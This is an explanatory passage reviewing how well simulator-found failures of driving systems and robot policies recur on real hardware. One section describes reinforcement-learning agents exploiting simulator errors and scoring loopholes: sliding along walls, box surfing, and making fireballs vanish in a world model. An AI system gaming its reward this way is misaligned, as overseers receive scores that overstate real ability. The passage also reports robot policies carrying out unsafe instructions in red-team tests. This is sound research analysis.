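On roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product of the two failure rates was zero. On roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, it failed every time in both simulators, so the product was 1.

The researchers compared these results with a "digital twin", a model of one particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale car called the Donkey Car. In the twin, the car passed every road in the first group and failed half of those in the second, which matched the combined verdict on both. For one network, the correlation with the twin's failure rates across all groups was 0.71 for the combination, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. The combination correlated more strongly with the twin than either simulator alone in four of six comparisons, and less strongly than both in one.

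These are modest gains, and the digital twin is itself a simulator. Earlier work had found that a network's steering angles were distributed similarly in the twin and on the physical car, which is some reason to trust the twin. But similar steering overall doesn't guarantee the same failures, and nobody drove the physical car on these roads. The multiplication also has an odd effect when the simulators agree, because if the car fails half the time in both, the combined figure is only a quarter.

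### Searching in two simulators at once

The digital-siblings method compares the simulators only after each search has finished, so a search can spend hours on failures that occur in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduced MultiSim, which compares the simulators during the search.

1. The program generates 20 random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
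2. It runs the driving system on every road in two simulators and records how far the car strayed from the lane centre in each. More than 2.2 metres is a failure.
3. It ranks the roads, favouring those where the car strayed far in both simulators, where the two distances were similar, and where the road differed from earlier ones.
4. It makes new roads by swapping segments between highly ranked ones and slightly changing some angles or lengths, and returns to step 2 until time runs out, usually after six hours.
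5. The researchers take up to three failing roads of each type and run them five times in a third simulator, which the search hasn't used. A failure is "valid" only if the car fails all five times.

BeamNG, Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator each served in turn as the third simulator. The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems of different designs. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for the digital-siblings method and 47% for a search in one simulator.

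The gap between 47% and 70% overstates the benefit of the joint search. To count as valid, a failure from a single-simulator search had to appear again in both of the other simulators, while a MultiSim failure had already appeared in two and had to appear in only one more. If two-thirds of the single-simulator failures would have appeared in a second simulator, discarding the other third would raise the valid share from 47% to about 70% with no change to the search. The digital-siblings method had the same advantage as MultiSim, so the fairer comparison is 65% with 70%. Still, checking any failure found in one simulator against a second seems well worth doing, and Sorokin and colleagues recommend it.

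The results behind these averages also varied widely between driving systems. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, the share of failures that were valid was 99% for one driving system, 98% for another, and only about 25% for the third. The best pair for the third system was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. An engineer with a new driving system wouldn't know in advance which pair to use.

There is another reason to be cautious about the 99%. Udacity was the third simulator in that case, and Sorokin and colleagues noticed that its simulated car couldn't steer as sharply as the others. They suggest this may explain both the many failures that occurred only in Udacity and its apparent reliability in confirming failures. A simulator in which the car failed on every road would confirm 100% of failures. Udacity wasn't nearly that bad, since all three systems completed a set of 16 easier roads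 in every simulator. But to interpret the 99%, we would also need to know how often the car failed in Udacity on roads it had passed in the other two.

### One road with three results

Sorokin and colleagues give the example of a 70-metre road with a sharp right bend, a sharp left and a gentle right. The same driving system left the lane in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. The table shows what would happen to this road in each kind of search if each simulator gave the same result on every run.

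| Search runs in | Result during the search | Result of the later check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG | Fails | Fails in Donkey, passes in Udacity | Invalid |
| Donkey | Fails | Fails in BeamNG, passes in Udacity | Invalid |
| Udacity | Passes | No check | Not reported |
| BeamNG and Donkey | Fails in both | Passes in Udacity | Invalid |
| Udacity and either of the others | Fails in one | No check | Not reported |

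The road never counts as a valid failure, even though the car failed on it in two of the three simulators. A majority vote would always count it as one. Neither rule can show whether a real car would leave the lane there, because no one has built the road and driven it. The car passed in Udacity, where it steers least sharply, so Udacity isn't simply a harsher test than the others.

Requiring failure in all five repeat runs is similarly strict. A road on which the car crashes in four of five runs would be invalid under this rule, but a real car that crashed that often would be extremely dangerous. The rule makes sense for choosing a few failures to investigate first, but not for deciding that the others are harmless.

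### When agreement is wrong

These studies call a failure "valid" when the simulators agree on it, without requiring confirmation on a road. Agreement is good evidence only if the simulators' errors are independent, and here they are partly shared. Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies. The researchers also gave all three simulators the same plain scenery and sunny weather to make the tests comparable. If a driving system fails because of something unrealistic in that scenery, it may well fail in all three.

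In the earlier invented example, suppose half of the 50 artifacts come from a simplification that both simulators share. All 25 will also appear in the second simulator, along with two or three of the others. The share of real faults among the reproduced failures then falls from 89% to 59%, and adding a third simulator with the same simplification wouldn't filter out those 25.

A system can also pass in several simulators and still fail in the real world. The modular system in the model-car tests passed in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean, and it would presumably pass in other simulators with the same flaw. Comparing simulators can reduce false alarms, but it can't reveal a failure that they all miss.

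The opposite problem arises when only one simulator can represent the cause of a failure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators with simple, fast ones, using two driving systems and 592 scenarios. The detailed simulators were CARLA and BeamNG. The simple ones leave out much of the physics or sensing, and one gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but almost all the matches were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

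For either system, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other. Based on the published figures, if failures in the two simulators had been unrelated, roughly 4% of scenarios for one system and 1% for the other would have failed in both. The actual overlap was no higher than expected by chance, though only about ten scenarios failed in both. In a test where another car cuts in ahead, six searches in the simple simulator ran about 3,700 tests and found no failure that held up in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each. Keeping only the failures seen in both simulators would have discarded most of those the detailed simulator found.

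SimFusion instead learns to predict where the two simulators will disagree on a test's result, runs those tests in the detailed one, and runs the rest in the fast one. This found about twice as many failures as searching only in the detailed simulator for the same time, but it still missed some failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in a pedestrian-crossing scenario and 16% failed in a motorway scenario.

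All these counts treat the detailed simulator's results as correct. Both driving systems also run on full-size research vehicles, a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich, so engineers could repeat some of the tests on a track. A few dozen track runs, split between cases where the simulators agree and cases where they disagree, would measure how well agreement between simulators predicts the real vehicle's behavior.

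## Robot trials: simulated scores and simulated hazards checked on hardware

A robot arm on a table is much cheaper to test than a car on a track, so roboticists have compared simulators with real machines over thousands of runs. Most comparisons measure success rates, such as how often a policy gets a block into a bowl. Only a few test whether a dangerous act seen in simulation also happens on the real arm. The policies in the newer studies are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

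### Two measures of agreement

Roboticists usually report two numbers. One is the Pearson correlation, the standard name for the coefficient $r$ defined earlier. The other is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly a simulator misorders the policies. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, give it as

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_n}{n}, \qquad V_i = \max_{j \in M_i} |R_i - R_j|$$

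where $n$ is the number of policies, $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $M_i$ is the set of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to policy $i$. If that set is empty, $V_i$ is 0. For each policy, the formula finds the misordered partner with the largest real difference in success, and then it averages those differences. An MMRV of 0 means that every pair is in the right order.

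Here is an invented example with three policies and two simulators.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 50% |

Simulator X ranks B above A, a small error because their real success rates differ by only 10 points. Its MMRV is the average of 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, or about 0.07, and its correlation is 0.94. Simulator Y makes the same error and also ranks C above A, although A succeeds four times as often as C on the real robot. Its MMRV is 0.43 and its correlation is −0.47.

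Simulator X also understates the success of every policy by 10 to 30 points, and neither measure penalizes it for that.

### Matching the simulated test to the real one

The correlation between simulated and real scores depends heavily on how closely the simulated tasks match the real ones. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five vision networks, which turn camera images into features that a policy can use. They trained policies with each network for four real tasks: pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. They first compared the real success rates with scores on CortexBench, a standard set of 17 simulated tasks, few of which matched the real ones. The correlation was −0.475, so higher simulated scores tended to go with lower real ones.

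The team then compared the real results with simulations of the same four tasks. They used as many demonstrations in simulation as on the real robots and tested the last saved version of each policy instead of picking the best one afterwards. The correlation rose to 0.895.

That correlation is high partly because it combines easy and hard tasks. Reaching a position was easy both in simulation and on the real arm, and pushing a cube was hard in both, which raises the correlation even if the simulated scores don't predict which networks do better on a given task. Within each task, the published success rates give correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, each based on only five networks. Two networks that scored 77% in the simulated bottle task scored 63% and 43% on the real arm.

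The 0.895 correlation also doesn't show that any particular policy behaved the same way in simulation and on hardware. Silwal and colleagues trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones. Most of the simulator-trained policies failed on the real arms. In the bottle task, these policies succeeded in 70% to 87% of simulated runs but never on the real arm. The correlation can help an engineer choose a vision network, but it isn't enough for a safety tester, who needs to know what a particular policy will do.

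### Newer simulators and world models

More recent studies test the same policy, or nearly the same one, both in simulation and on hardware. Jain and colleagues film a real scene for a few minutes, rebuild its appearance with Gaussian splatting, and simulate the motion with an ordinary physics simulator. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method.

Other groups test policies in a world model, a video generator that predicts the next camera images from the robot's movements without solving equations of motion. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this in *RoboWorld*, and Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) do it in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) take the same approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a Google DeepMind study built on the company's Veo video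 generator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing physics-based simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM.

| Study | Policies | Real runs | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 20 per policy in each of 6 scenes | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 | 15 per policy in each of 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
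| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Existing results from RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark | 0.989 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 designs at several stages of training | 20 per version in each of 4 tasks | Strong and positive in all 4 tasks |
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | More than 1,600 in all | 0.86 for one policy across several kinds of change to the scene |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 1,115 in all | 0.40 (SIMPLER), 0.73 (VLA-Arena) and 0.79 (REALM) |

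The highest coefficients should be read with some caution. With only three policies, unrelated simulated and real scores would correlate at 0.98 or more about one time in sixteen, and would rank the policies in the same order one time in six. Wang and colleagues also made a high correlation easier to get by including half-trained versions of their policies, which should score lower than the finished ones in almost any simulator.

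*A Practical Recipe* reports the lowest figures and is the only one of these six studies that didn't introduce a simulator or test method. It also varied the tests in more ways than the others did, and the results depended on the kind of change. In VLA-Arena, the correlation was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed conditions like lighting and blur. Reporting a single coefficient for a whole simulator can leave out such differences.

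In that study, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies' performance most on the real arm, followed by changes in the table layout. REALM gave the same order, but in VLA-Arena the layout changes hurt performance far more than the unfamiliar objects did. A red team that relied on VLA-Arena might therefore spend most of its time on the wrong weakness, even though VLA-Arena's average correlation was nearly as high as REALM's.

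As in the model-car tests, simulated images were a major source of error. Jain and colleagues ran a real arm while feeding its policy simulated images, and concluded that the images caused most of the mismatch. They reduced the mismatch by briefly training each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, but too much extra training lowered the correlation again. The training also slightly alters the policy being tested in the simulator, which could matter in a safety test because it might remove a dangerous behavior or add one.

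### Simulators that understate or overstate success

Sato and colleagues found simulated success rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones, except for one weak policy that scored the same in both. The Veo-based world model also understated success. In three of the four tasks Wang and colleagues tested, however, policies scored slightly higher in the world model than on the real robot. An engineer therefore has no standard correction to apply to a new simulator without first running some real tests.

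If a failed run can break something or hurt someone, a simulator that understates success will tend to produce false alarms, and one that overstates it will tend to miss real dangers. Either simulator may be good enough for choosing the best of several policies.

### Why a high correlation says little about one dangerous act

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 20% of runs, both in a simulator and on a real robot. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. Now suppose the best policy never hits anyone in the simulator, but in 2 of every 100 real runs it hits a nearby person's hand while still getting the block into the bowl. Both measures stay the same, because the score depends only on where the block ends up. Even if each hit counted as a failed run, the policy's real score would fall only from 80% to 78%, and the correlation would hardly change.

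Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to move their test scenes to places such as a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and an underwater station, then ran the policies there in the world model. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with the leaderboard from ordinary real-robot tests. They take this as a sign that the method could check robots before they enter such places, but nobody ran a real robot in any of them. If the correlation barely changes when the surroundings change completely, it probably reflects the general ability of the policies, and it's a poor guide to what a robot would do with a particular valve in a nuclear plant.

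Objects in video generated by world models sometimes vanish, which also makes individual events hard to assess. A robot may pick up the right object and then fail to place it because the object has disappeared. Jeon and colleagues use a language model that can interpret images to score each run from 0 to 5, with credit for progress made before the video went wrong. This ranked policies better than pass-or-fail scoring, and it works because the errors largely average out over 4,186 runs. But if a knife vanishes in a hazard test just before the gripper reaches it, the tester gets no result.

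### Unsafe acts in generated video

A physics-based simulator needs a 3D model of every object, and soft or flexible things such as hands are hard to simulate. A world model can start from an edited photograph instead. Choromanski and colleagues used this to search for unsafe acts by a two-armed robot:

1. The team generates requests paired with images of a table that contains a hazard. A language model discards the pairs in which the request alone, or the image alone, is enough to tell what would be safe.
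2. An image editor adds the hazard to a picture from the robot's overhead camera, and a version of Veo draws matching views for the other three cameras.
3. The policy receives the images and the request, and chooses its next movements.
4. Another version of Veo, with extra training on robot recordings, draws what the cameras would show after those movements. The policy receives the new images, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for eight seconds of video.
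5. The researchers check the video for unsafe behavior.

In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors lay on it, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behavior on the real robot.

These two cases are good evidence that generated video can reveal a real hazard. They don't show how often hazards in generated video recur on the robot, because the study doesn't report how many scenes the team generated, how many contained an unsafe act, or how many the team tried to repeat on the robot. The 1,600 real trials don't provide that rate either, since they measured success at ordinary tasks, some with a new background, an extra object on the table or an unfamiliar object to pick up.

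The study also shows how a false alarm could arise. In one generated video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. If a glass appeared under the gripper this way, the robot might seem to crush it. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact, especially with small objects, is still hard for the model to simulate. Jain and colleagues similarly found that Ctrl-World, an openly available world model, made so many errors when the robot touched objects that people struggled to score the videos. It also clearly misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. Robots do most of their damage through contact, so a hazard test needs to simulate contact accurately.

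Some of the limits in the Veo study have eased. Its eight-second videos can't show a hazard that develops slowly, such as a cloth left on a hot stove. The runs by Jeon and colleagues last 30 seconds, and Wang and colleagues kept their world model stable for more than ten minutes. But Jeon and colleagues say that keeping objects consistent during long contact is still a main challenge.

### Hazards placed in the robot's path

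A search in a physics-based simulator can put a hazard where the robot is most likely to hit it. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first records how a policy moves in a harmless scene. It then places a dangerous or fragile object where the gripper passes, closes or moves back and forth. If the robot avoids the object, *RedVLA* moves it about a centimetre towards the closest point on the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same, and the robot can still complete the task safely.

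The search produced an unsafe act in 64.9% to 95.5% of attempts across the six policies tested. In most of these cases the policy hadn't broken down, since the robot either completed its task or was handling the right objects when it acted unsafely.

Those percentages count searches that succeeded within ten adjustments, so they are higher than the chance of an unsafe act in any one run. When the researchers reran each policy in the same simulator on the scenes found for it, a single run produced the unsafe act 46% to 71% of the time, and five runs produced it at least once 64% to 89% of the time. A single safe run on a real robot would therefore be weak evidence that the simulated hazard was a false alarm.

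Zhang and colleagues tested two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, on a real Franka arm, a common research robot. The robot had to pick up a cup, a carrot or a pear and put it on a bowl. Without hazards, the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path. The robot grasped the knife in the cup and pear tasks, and knocked over the cups in the carrot and pear tasks. It acted unsafely in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task.

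Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if nine of the ten were unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 60% to 98%. More importantly, the researchers placed the objects by hand, following the same idea that guided the search, rather than recreating particular simulated scenes. The result shows that the same kind of failure occurs on a real arm, where a policy grabs or hits whatever lies in its usual path, but not how many of the individual scenes found by the search would also produce failures there. A knife lying directly on the target is also probably more likely to cause a failure than many of the simulated hazards, which could explain why the real rate was higher than the rate in simulated repeats.

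### Instructions that a robot should refuse

Some hazards come from the instruction itself. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated tasks that need almost the same movements but differ in whether they are safe, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. The pairs help to separate good judgment from clumsiness, since a robot may fail to hand over the knife only because it can't hold one.

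The team trained π0 only on safe tasks, then tested it on both safe and unsafe ones. In simulation, it completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones, averaged over ten pairs. They repeated the comparison on a real Franka arm with five groups of tasks and 100 runs for each instruction. They used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and other harmless props in place of the dangerous items, and an operator had an emergency stop within reach. They also tested a version of π0 trained on examples of refusal, in which the arm approaches and then returns to its starting position.

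| Task on the real arm | Safe version completed | Unsafe version completed | Unsafe version completed after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

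The real arm completed the unsafe task in 198 of 500 runs before refusal training and in 2 of 500 afterwards. In simulation, unsafe completions also fell, from 33% to 4%. These trials are the strongest evidence among these studies that a kind of danger found in simulation recurs on hardware, because they include hundreds of runs and a matched safe task for comparison.

The results probably agree closely because the fault comes from what the policy learned and has little to do with friction or camera noise. Nothing in π0's training had taught it to refuse. That fault could appear in simulation even if the simulator got many physical details wrong, much as Apollo's indecision about the hesitating pedestrian could appear with a simulated car. A hazard that depends on exactly where a gripper touches a glass would probably recur less reliably on hardware.

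The details matched less well than the overall pattern. After refusal training, most of the remaining unsafe acts in simulation occurred in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions were easy to confuse, including the baby task. The real arm had no unsafe completions in 100 runs of the baby task. The simulator seems to have exaggerated this weakness, although the true rate on the arm could still be as high as about 3%.

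The results for the real arm also leave out near misses, because they count only completed acts. In simulation, the original π0 reached the point just before harm in 61% of unsafe runs, almost twice as often as it completed the unsafe task. Chen and colleagues note that in long tasks, such as mixing cleaning products, the arm can begin the dangerous procedure and then fail because it loses its grip. The 17% figure for that task therefore does little to show whether the robot would have stopped by itself.

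This study gives another reason not to treat success scores as a measure of safety. As the policies got better at the safe tasks during training, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, so a simulator that ranks policies perfectly by success could put the most dangerous one first. Zhang and colleagues found a similar relationship across related policies. OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of harmless simulated tasks, and the search for hazards worked on it 64.9% of the time. For an improved version, the figures were 97.1% and 90.5%.

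### Which hazards get a real test

In the Veo and *RedVLA* studies, the researchers chose which hazards to try on a real robot, which can make recurrence look more common than it is. Suppose a simulator produces 100 unsafe acts. The researchers try the ten that look most convincing, six recur, and the paper shows three. A reader sees three recurrences out of three, although the rate among the ten was 60% and the rate among the other 90 was probably lower. There's no sign that this happened in either study, but neither reports the counts that would rule it out.

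The researchers also staged the real scenes to match the simulated ones or to put the hazard in the robot's way. Staging is the right way to check whether a failure is a simulator artifact, but how often the failure occurs in ordinary use depends on how common scenes like a knife on top of a pear are. Props may also change the result, since a policy may react differently to a mannequin than to a moving child.

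None of these hazard studies tested a real arm on scenes that the robot had passed safely in simulation, so they provide no miss rate, which is probably the larger gap for a safety tester.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made predictions for twelve changes to a robot's surroundings, including coloured lighting, a person standing nearby and a different table height. They then tested all twelve on a real arm, whether or not they expected trouble, which avoided choosing only the dramatic cases. They ran each of two policies at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 runs in all.

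Their method, RoboART, predicts a policy's success rate under each change without simulating any movement. An image editor applies the change to about 100 photographs taken at the start of ordinary runs. The program then compares the policy's internal representation of each edited photograph with those of the policy's training images, and flags the photograph as abnormal if the difference exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the program flags about 35% of the unedited photographs, matching the policy's failure rate in ordinary runs. The predicted success rate is the share of edited photographs that the program doesn't flag.

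On average, the predictions differed from the real success rates by 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. The real success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the height changed, and hardly changed when a person stood nearby. Majumdar and colleagues say that even an error of 0.19 is roughly within the noise of 20 real runs. That seems generous, because noise alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. An error of 0.10 is close to the lowest that such a test could show, but much of the 0.19 must come from the method itself.

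The predictions were accurate enough to guide further training. The team collected about an hour of new training data under each of the three changes predicted to hurt one policy most, and the policy's success rate under those changes rose two- to sevenfold. But the task was only to grasp objects, and a failed grasp isn't usually dangerous. The method also can't detect a change that doesn't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

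A similar design would work for dangerous acts. Researchers could draw scenes at random from the unsafe and safe results of a simulated search, repeat each several times on a real arm, and publish every outcome. Chen and colleagues ran 500 unsafe trials for each version of their policy, enough to repeat 50 scenes ten times each. A smaller random sample would still help, because statistical methods can combine a few real runs with many simulated ones.

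## When an agent or a test search exploits the simulator

Most of the policies in the robot hazard tests learned from human demonstrations, so simulator errors had little influence on what they learned. Many other policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and repeats those that score higher. The program can therefore learn actions that work only because of an error in the simulator.

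### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured how much one such error worsened the predictions of Habitat, a simulator used for a public navigation contest in 2019. An agent has to reach a point in an unfamiliar building, given only the point's distance and direction. It can turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

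The team trained nine agents in simulated buildings. They then set up three layouts of cardboard boxes in a real room, scanned each one with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each agent made 45 runs on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and the same 45 runs in the simulated copies of the room, for 810 runs in all.

With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues traced much of the mismatch to what happened when an agent hit something:

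1. An agent that is touching a wall chooses to move forward, at an angle into the wall.
2. Habitat lets the agent slide along the wall to a new position. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes movement smoother for human players.
3. The scoring program measures the move as a straight line from the old position to the new one. At a corner, that line can cut through the obstacle, so the recorded path can be shorter than any path a robot could drive.
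4. Training rewards short successful paths, so agents learn to cut corners by pushing into obstacles.
5. On the real robot, bump sensors force a stop on contact, and the same command gets the robot nowhere.

The researchers then tested the same agents in Habitat with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of random movement error. The best of these 22 settings, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also counts path length, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The contest's settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off.

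Only three of the nine agents had trained with sliding on. The table shows the average of the published path-length scores for each group. A score of 1 means every run succeeded by the shortest path.

| | Trained with sliding (3 agents) | Trained without sliding (6 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Copy of the room, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Copy of the room, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
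| Other simulated buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Other simulated buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

In the other buildings, the two groups did about equally well with sliding on, but the performance of the agents that had trained with sliding dropped much more when it was turned off. This suggests that they had learned to depend on it. On the real robot, though, they scored no worse than the others, perhaps because a room with a few boxes has fewer corners where an agent might rely on sliding than a furnished home does. The agents trained without sliding had also trained with movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

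Sliding distorted the results even for the six agents that had never trained with it. For these agents, the correlation between simulated and real-robot performance, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.61 with sliding on and 0.92 with it off. The sliding rule was too lenient for every agent that touched a wall, whether or not the agent had learned to exploit it. An evaluator should therefore look for lenient rules in a simulator even if no agent seems to be exploiting them.

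These correlations are rough because they come from nine agents. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.18 is about −0.55 to 0.75, and for the 0.844 it is about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best setting using the same agents and room they used to measure its correlation, so that setting would probably predict a little less well with other agents or in other rooms.

### Falling creatures, surfing seekers and a fluttering fish

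Exploits like this are much older than Habitat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best candidates in each generation with small random changes. In one experiment from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that moved quickly over the ground. They became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, which gave them a high average speed during the ten-second test.

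The falling creatures used a loophole in the scoring, not an error in the physics. A tall machine would fall over in the real world too and get the same good score. Sims's swimming creatures, by contrast, exploited the simulator by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the calculation of motion built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

A simulator exploit can hide a serious danger. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Some of the evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing, although the real force could have destroyed the aircraft.

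OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall at a certain angle so that the seekers couldn't use them.

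Simple simulators also cause this problem. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish trained with a water model that gave the same result for a large, slow tail stroke and a small, fast flutter. Training produced the flutter, but the real motor didn't reproduce it. The paper's remedy is to limit the policy's output to a few numbers that describe a swimming stroke, so the simulated physics has to be right only for the strokes those numbers can produce.

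### Policies trained inside a learned world model

A world model can be easier to exploit than hand-written physics because it learns from recordings and may be badly wrong in situations the recordings don't cover. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained agents entirely inside the world model and tested them in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controls how random the world model's predictions are.

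| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the world model but did no better in the game than an agent choosing random actions, which scored 210. Ha and Schmidhuber saw an agent move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed.

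But the agent's tricks don't explain the whole gap. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the experiment, reports that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. As with sliding, the simulator was too easy even for agents that used no tricks.

More recent world models have the same weakness. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Policies trained inside Singh's rebuilt versions of the model fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. The world models had learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. Singh compared two simulators and didn't test a real robot, but a safety tester who relied on the world model would have had little warning of the falls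 in the physics simulator.

Better predictions didn't solve the problem. Singh took the original published model, in which policies do learn to walk, and trained it further on data from the physics simulator. All 18 resulting versions predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But in 13 of them, most of the policies trained failed to walk properly. The accuracy tests used recordings of good walking, while a policy in training tries many odd movements that the recordings don't contain.

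Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, used exploits to repair their world model. A humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the first version of the model, one policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another run, the hand stayed well away from the box but drew it closer, as if by an "invisible force". The team ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings.

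They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. A policy trained in the final model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. The study doesn't compare this policy with one trained in the unrepaired model, so it doesn't show how much of that success came from the repairs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes using the same idea during the simulator's training, with an opposing policy that looks for the simulator's errors.

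### A search for failures can exploit the simulator too

A program that searches for dangerous cases also optimizes a score, such as the smallest gap between a car and a cyclist. It will favour whichever failure is easiest to produce, which may be an artifact of the simulator. Exploits found by a search usually make the system under test look worse than it is, which leads to a false alarm, whereas an agent's own exploits usually make it look better than it is, which can lead to a miss.

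*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes an artifact that such a search might find. In a simulated test, a robot put a can where it belonged. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew away, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot. The paper tested more than ten robot policies and found that failures caused by simulated contact were frequent. No one was searching for dangerous behavior in these tests. A search that rewarded fast-moving or broken objects would probably produce many more of these failures, because a tiny change in an object's position can trigger one.

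*DriveFuzz* (2022) reports a search that exposed 34 bugs, 31 in the two driving systems under test and 3 in the CARLA simulator. The simulator's share of failures could be higher than its share of bugs, because a single simulator bug can cause many failures. In the lane-keeping tests described earlier, Sorokin and colleagues found that fewer than half of the failures from a search in one simulator also occurred in two others.

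Simulator bugs can also hide failures from a search. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for crashes that driving simulators fail to register as collisions. A search rewarded for collisions gets no reward for such a crash, so it moves on to other cases and may never return to a real danger.

### Why the worst results contain the most error

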